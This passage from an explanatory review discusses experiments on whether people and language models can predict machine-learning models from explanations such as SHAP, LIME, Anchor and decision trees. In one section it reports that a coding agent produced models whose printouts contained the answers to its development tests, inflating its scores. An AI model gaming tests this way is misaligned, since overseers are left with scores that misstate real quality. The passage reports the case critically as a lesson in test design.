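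The paper describes the models as functionally identical, which is true of the visible and hidden versions of each formula. But the two-input and eight-input formulas are different predictor functions, and the researchers only constrained their predictions, rounded to the nearest 100,000 dollars, to agree on a chosen set of apartments. For example, changing the maintenance fee affects only the eight-input formula. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of seeing the coefficients, but the people with eight inputs also had a more complicated function to grasp.

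Being able to predict the model's output did not help people notice its mistakes. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula were worse at correcting the model's absurdly high price for a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Correcting a price requires judging whether it is right, and people can predict the model's price without recognizing that it is wrong.

### How much an explanation adds

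People who know the subject may be able to predict a model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. If a model classifies about 90 per cent of film reviews correctly, someone who can tell a positive review from a negative one will predict its output about 90 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed this advantage by choosing test cases so that the model was wrong in half of them.

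In the study, 32 students tried to predict the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below 50,000 dollars. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. The new cases had no explanations, because some methods include the predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. The what-if test also had two rounds, and its explanations covered only the original input, not the changed one.

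Only two results were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. A method that compares each input with the most similar of several stored examples raised what-if accuracy by almost 10 points, from an average of 63 per cent. Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons of this kind, so about one would probably have looked significant by chance. But the groups were small, so benefits from other methods may have gone undetected.

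In one case, the network had rated a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and an explanation method called Anchor gave that word alone as a sufficient condition for the rating. The students then had to predict the rating of an altered review in which "bittersweet" had become "teary" and some other words had also changed. Anchor's rule covers only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it could not help them predict the new rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct. As with paths through decision trees, a condition that guarantees an output does not necessarily show what would change it.

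The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings did not predict whether a student would answer correctly. A display that combined several methods received some of the highest ratings, but it improved accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

### Predicting well and naming the wrong rule

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between how clear an explanation seems, how well it helps people predict the model, and how correctly it describes the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct an explanation was and measured the effect on the other two qualities.

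Baer and colleagues showed 200 people wavy curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. A short bump or dip at a random position determined each curve's class. The rest of the curve had bumps and dips of similar size, so people could not easily tell which one mattered. The explanation was a coloured band that marked the important stretch without showing whether to look for a bump or a dip. For one group the band covered exactly the right stretch, and for the others it was shifted to overlap that stretch by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. The task used no trained model. The researchers set each curve's class when they generated it, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

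Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's predictions were clearly less accurate when explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. Going from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference, probably because people were already close to guessing at 70 per cent.

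The average score with fully correct explanations combines some people who predicted most of the curves correctly with many others who stayed near 50 per cent. When the explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. Less correct explanations thus reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse.

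In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. When Baer and colleagues asked these 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 named the bumps and dips, 9 named something else, and 2 named no pattern. Wrong answers across the study included the curve's overall trend, how much it varied, and where the coloured band was. The 9 people can't all have been lucky, because someone who guesses gets at least 16 right only about once in 170 attempts.

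These 9 people may have learned to respond to bumps and dips without being able to describe what they were doing, as often happens with practical skills. They may instead have followed a different rule that usually gave the same answer. Some may have described the right pattern in words that the researchers did not recognise. The two people who classified the descriptions initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

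Knowing the rule did not always lead to good predictions either. Of the 17 people in the 85 per cent group who named the rule, only 8 predicted at least 16 curves correctly. When the band is slightly off, a person who knows to look for a bump may find one in the wrong place.

Self-ratings were a poor substitute for either test. In the groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap, about four in ten people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their groups' predictions were close to chance. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59 per cent agreed. Ratings and accuracy were related only in that group, mainly among people who predicted well. This fits what one would expect from Keil's illusion of depth, and it makes ratings least useful for finding the people who have misunderstood.

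### A decision tree for a game-playing agent

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained neural networks to play video games and then fitted simpler models to their moves. To test whether people could follow one of these simpler models, they gave 50 people a decision tree fitted to a network that played Ms. Pac-Man and asked them four questions about which move the tree would choose. They also recorded how long people took and how much they trusted the tree.

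Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension. Their experiment gives limited support for this because it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse with a formula. Also, the tree's inputs were numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen, with labels such as "feature 12" and no known meaning. A person could follow a path to the right move without knowing whether that move depended on a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit.

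Participants may have seen an earlier version of the tree than the published one. The values in the four questions run into the thousands, but the thresholds in the paper's worked example for the published tree are all below 21.

Even perfect answers would show only that people can predict the tree, which is a stand-in for the network. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree earned almost exactly the same score as the network. But in a lunar-landing game, one of the trees chose the same action as its network in only 78 per cent of situations, so someone who predicted that tree perfectly would still be wrong about the network in the other 22 per cent.

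### Language models as test subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now put the same kinds of questions to language models. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such tests, including 28 about the learned model as a whole, such as what its decision regions look like.

The language model GPT-4o, reading only the printed models, passed 66 per cent of the 157 held-out tests for a small tree and 69 per cent for plain linear regression. It passed only 17 per cent for a large neural network whose printout showed little about its function.

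The tests were meant to guide a coding agent in designing new models that language models can read easily. Some of the agent's models did very well on the 43 tests it could use during development and much worse on the held-back ones. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that many of the printouts contained the answers to the development tests. Because a model can score well this way without being easier to grasp, a test of grasp needs questions that nobody has prepared for.

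In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested explanations by having four language models, the simulators, predict the decisions of another model. That model was a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. It read medical notes and followed planted rules about code words. An AND rule required it to classify a case as urgent if the note contained both of two code words, while an OR rule required only one of them. The simulators saw the note and a summary of an explanation, but not the rule.

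SHAP and similar methods give each word a score for its contribution to the output. When both code words are present, these scores are the same whether the rule is AND or OR. Suppose the output is 1 if the rule applies and 0 otherwise. SHAP adds the words in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Under AND, the first code word adds 0 and the second adds 1, while under OR these values are reversed. Each code word comes before the other half the time, so both score ½ under either rule.

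The interaction between the two words does distinguish the rules. It is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the output when only those code words are present. For AND this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive sign means that the words work only together, and a negative sign means that each makes the other redundant.

Delaunay tested the simulators on 55 notes, of which 30 contained only some of the rule's code words. The table shows the share of correct predictions, using the version of SHAP that works with log-odds:

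| Simulator | No explanation | Scores for single words | Scores and interaction signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.982 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.745 | 0.800 | 0.964 |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.836 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.800 |

With no explanation or only single-word scores, the simulators mostly treated AND rules as OR rules. Without an explanation, Gemma4-31B was right about 44 of the 55 notes but wrong about all ten that contained just one of the two words an AND rule requires. With the interaction signs, it got all ten right. Tev1-4B got only one of the ten right with the same signs, and its overall accuracy did not change.

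Even with an overall accuracy of 80 per cent, a predictor may completely fail to understand how two inputs interact. Only the notes with exactly one of the two code words could show this failure, because AND and OR give the same output when both words are present or both are absent. The results come from 55 notes and a single target model, so the exact accuracies could easily change in a larger study.

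Lukassen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of electricity forecasts, using language models as stand-ins for lay readers. Adding a fluent explanation to the numbers did not improve the language models' accuracy on any of five tasks, including one about how the forecasts respond to changed inputs. Explanations did raise their stated confidence, and a control experiment indicated that this was due to the presence of text, not its content. In the task the paper calls forward simulation, the language models had to say how large the forecast's error was. That error depends on actual electricity use as well as on the forecasting model, so the task does not test whether a reader can predict the forecast.

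### What language models can show about people

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their tests measure whether people can interpret a model. When they replaced GPT-4o with other language models, the scores were similar, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. The language models therefore agree with one another, but they could all differ from people in the same way.

People may differ from language models in which kinds of model they predict well. A language model reads an additive model as a long table of numbers, whereas a person would look at a curve and see where it turns. People also tire, lose their place and avoid arithmetic. GPT-4o did slightly better with linear regression than with a small tree, but people in Slack and colleagues' experiment did much better with trees than with logistic regression. The tasks and layouts were too different for a direct comparison, but these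 results give no reason to assume that a ranking based on language models would hold for people.

Delaunay's negative result carries over to people better than the positive one. If two rules produce identical scores, no reader, human or language model, can use the scores to tell them apart. This follows from the arithmetic, so an experiment with people could only confirm it. But some readers can use the interaction signs better than others, as the difference between Gemma4-31B and Tev1-4B shows. People might need to be taught what the signs mean, or might do better with a sentence such as "both words are needed".

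Before running an experiment with people, researchers could therefore use language models to find explanations that lack the necessary information. If several capable language models fail on the same question, the representation may not contain the answer, which is worth checking. If they succeed, the information is probably there, but researchers still have to find out whether people can use it.

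### Prediction without grasp

People can predict a model's outputs correctly without grasping its function. They can fill in a worksheet line by line, rely on knowledge of the subject, recall memorised answers, or follow a default assumption that happens to suit most of the test cases. On this view, forward simulation measures whether people can produce outputs, which the calculator user could already do.

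Better experiments can rule out most of these shortcuts. Slack and colleagues gave people no blanks for recalculating. Hase and Bansal included as many wrong predictions as right ones, so knowing the subject did not help. Held-back questions show whether people have memorised answers, and Delaunay's notes with a single code word revealed a default assumption. Someone who still predicts well without these shortcuts must have learned something about how the output depends on the input.

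The 9 people in Baer and colleagues' experiment are the hardest case, because they had no obvious shortcut and still named the wrong rule. They understood something by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's criterion, since they reliably gave correct answers about new curves, but they fell short of Hills's criterion because they could not correctly explain why the AI chose a class. Baer and colleagues take a middle position, treating successful prediction as evidence of understanding but holding that no single ability captures all of it.

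A further test could show what such people had learned. Suppose a letting agent predicts the rents of twenty flats correctly but says that the predictor uses the number of rooms, which is not one of its inputs. The examiner could ask her about a large flat with one room and a small flat with four. If her answers follow the floor area, she has grasped the effect of area but misdescribes it, and it seems right to credit her with some grasp of the function. If they follow the number of rooms, she succeeded earlier only because larger flats usually have more rooms, and it does not seem right to give her that credit.

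People can also fail a test despite grasping the function. An agent who knows the linear formula may still miscalculate the rent of a 73-square-metre flat at 6.4 kilometres, because she has to work out 300 + 876 − 320 in her head. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they could not remember what they had learned from the examples, which they were not allowed to consult while predicting. Accepting approximate answers, or asking only whether the rent rises or falls, would make the results depend less on arithmetic and memory.

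A more basic limitation is that the experiments with people described here asked about one input or one change at a time. The person with the table would pass any such test about rents. To distinguish her from a colleague who grasps the formula, an examiner would have to ask about many flats at once and give both thirty seconds to answer.
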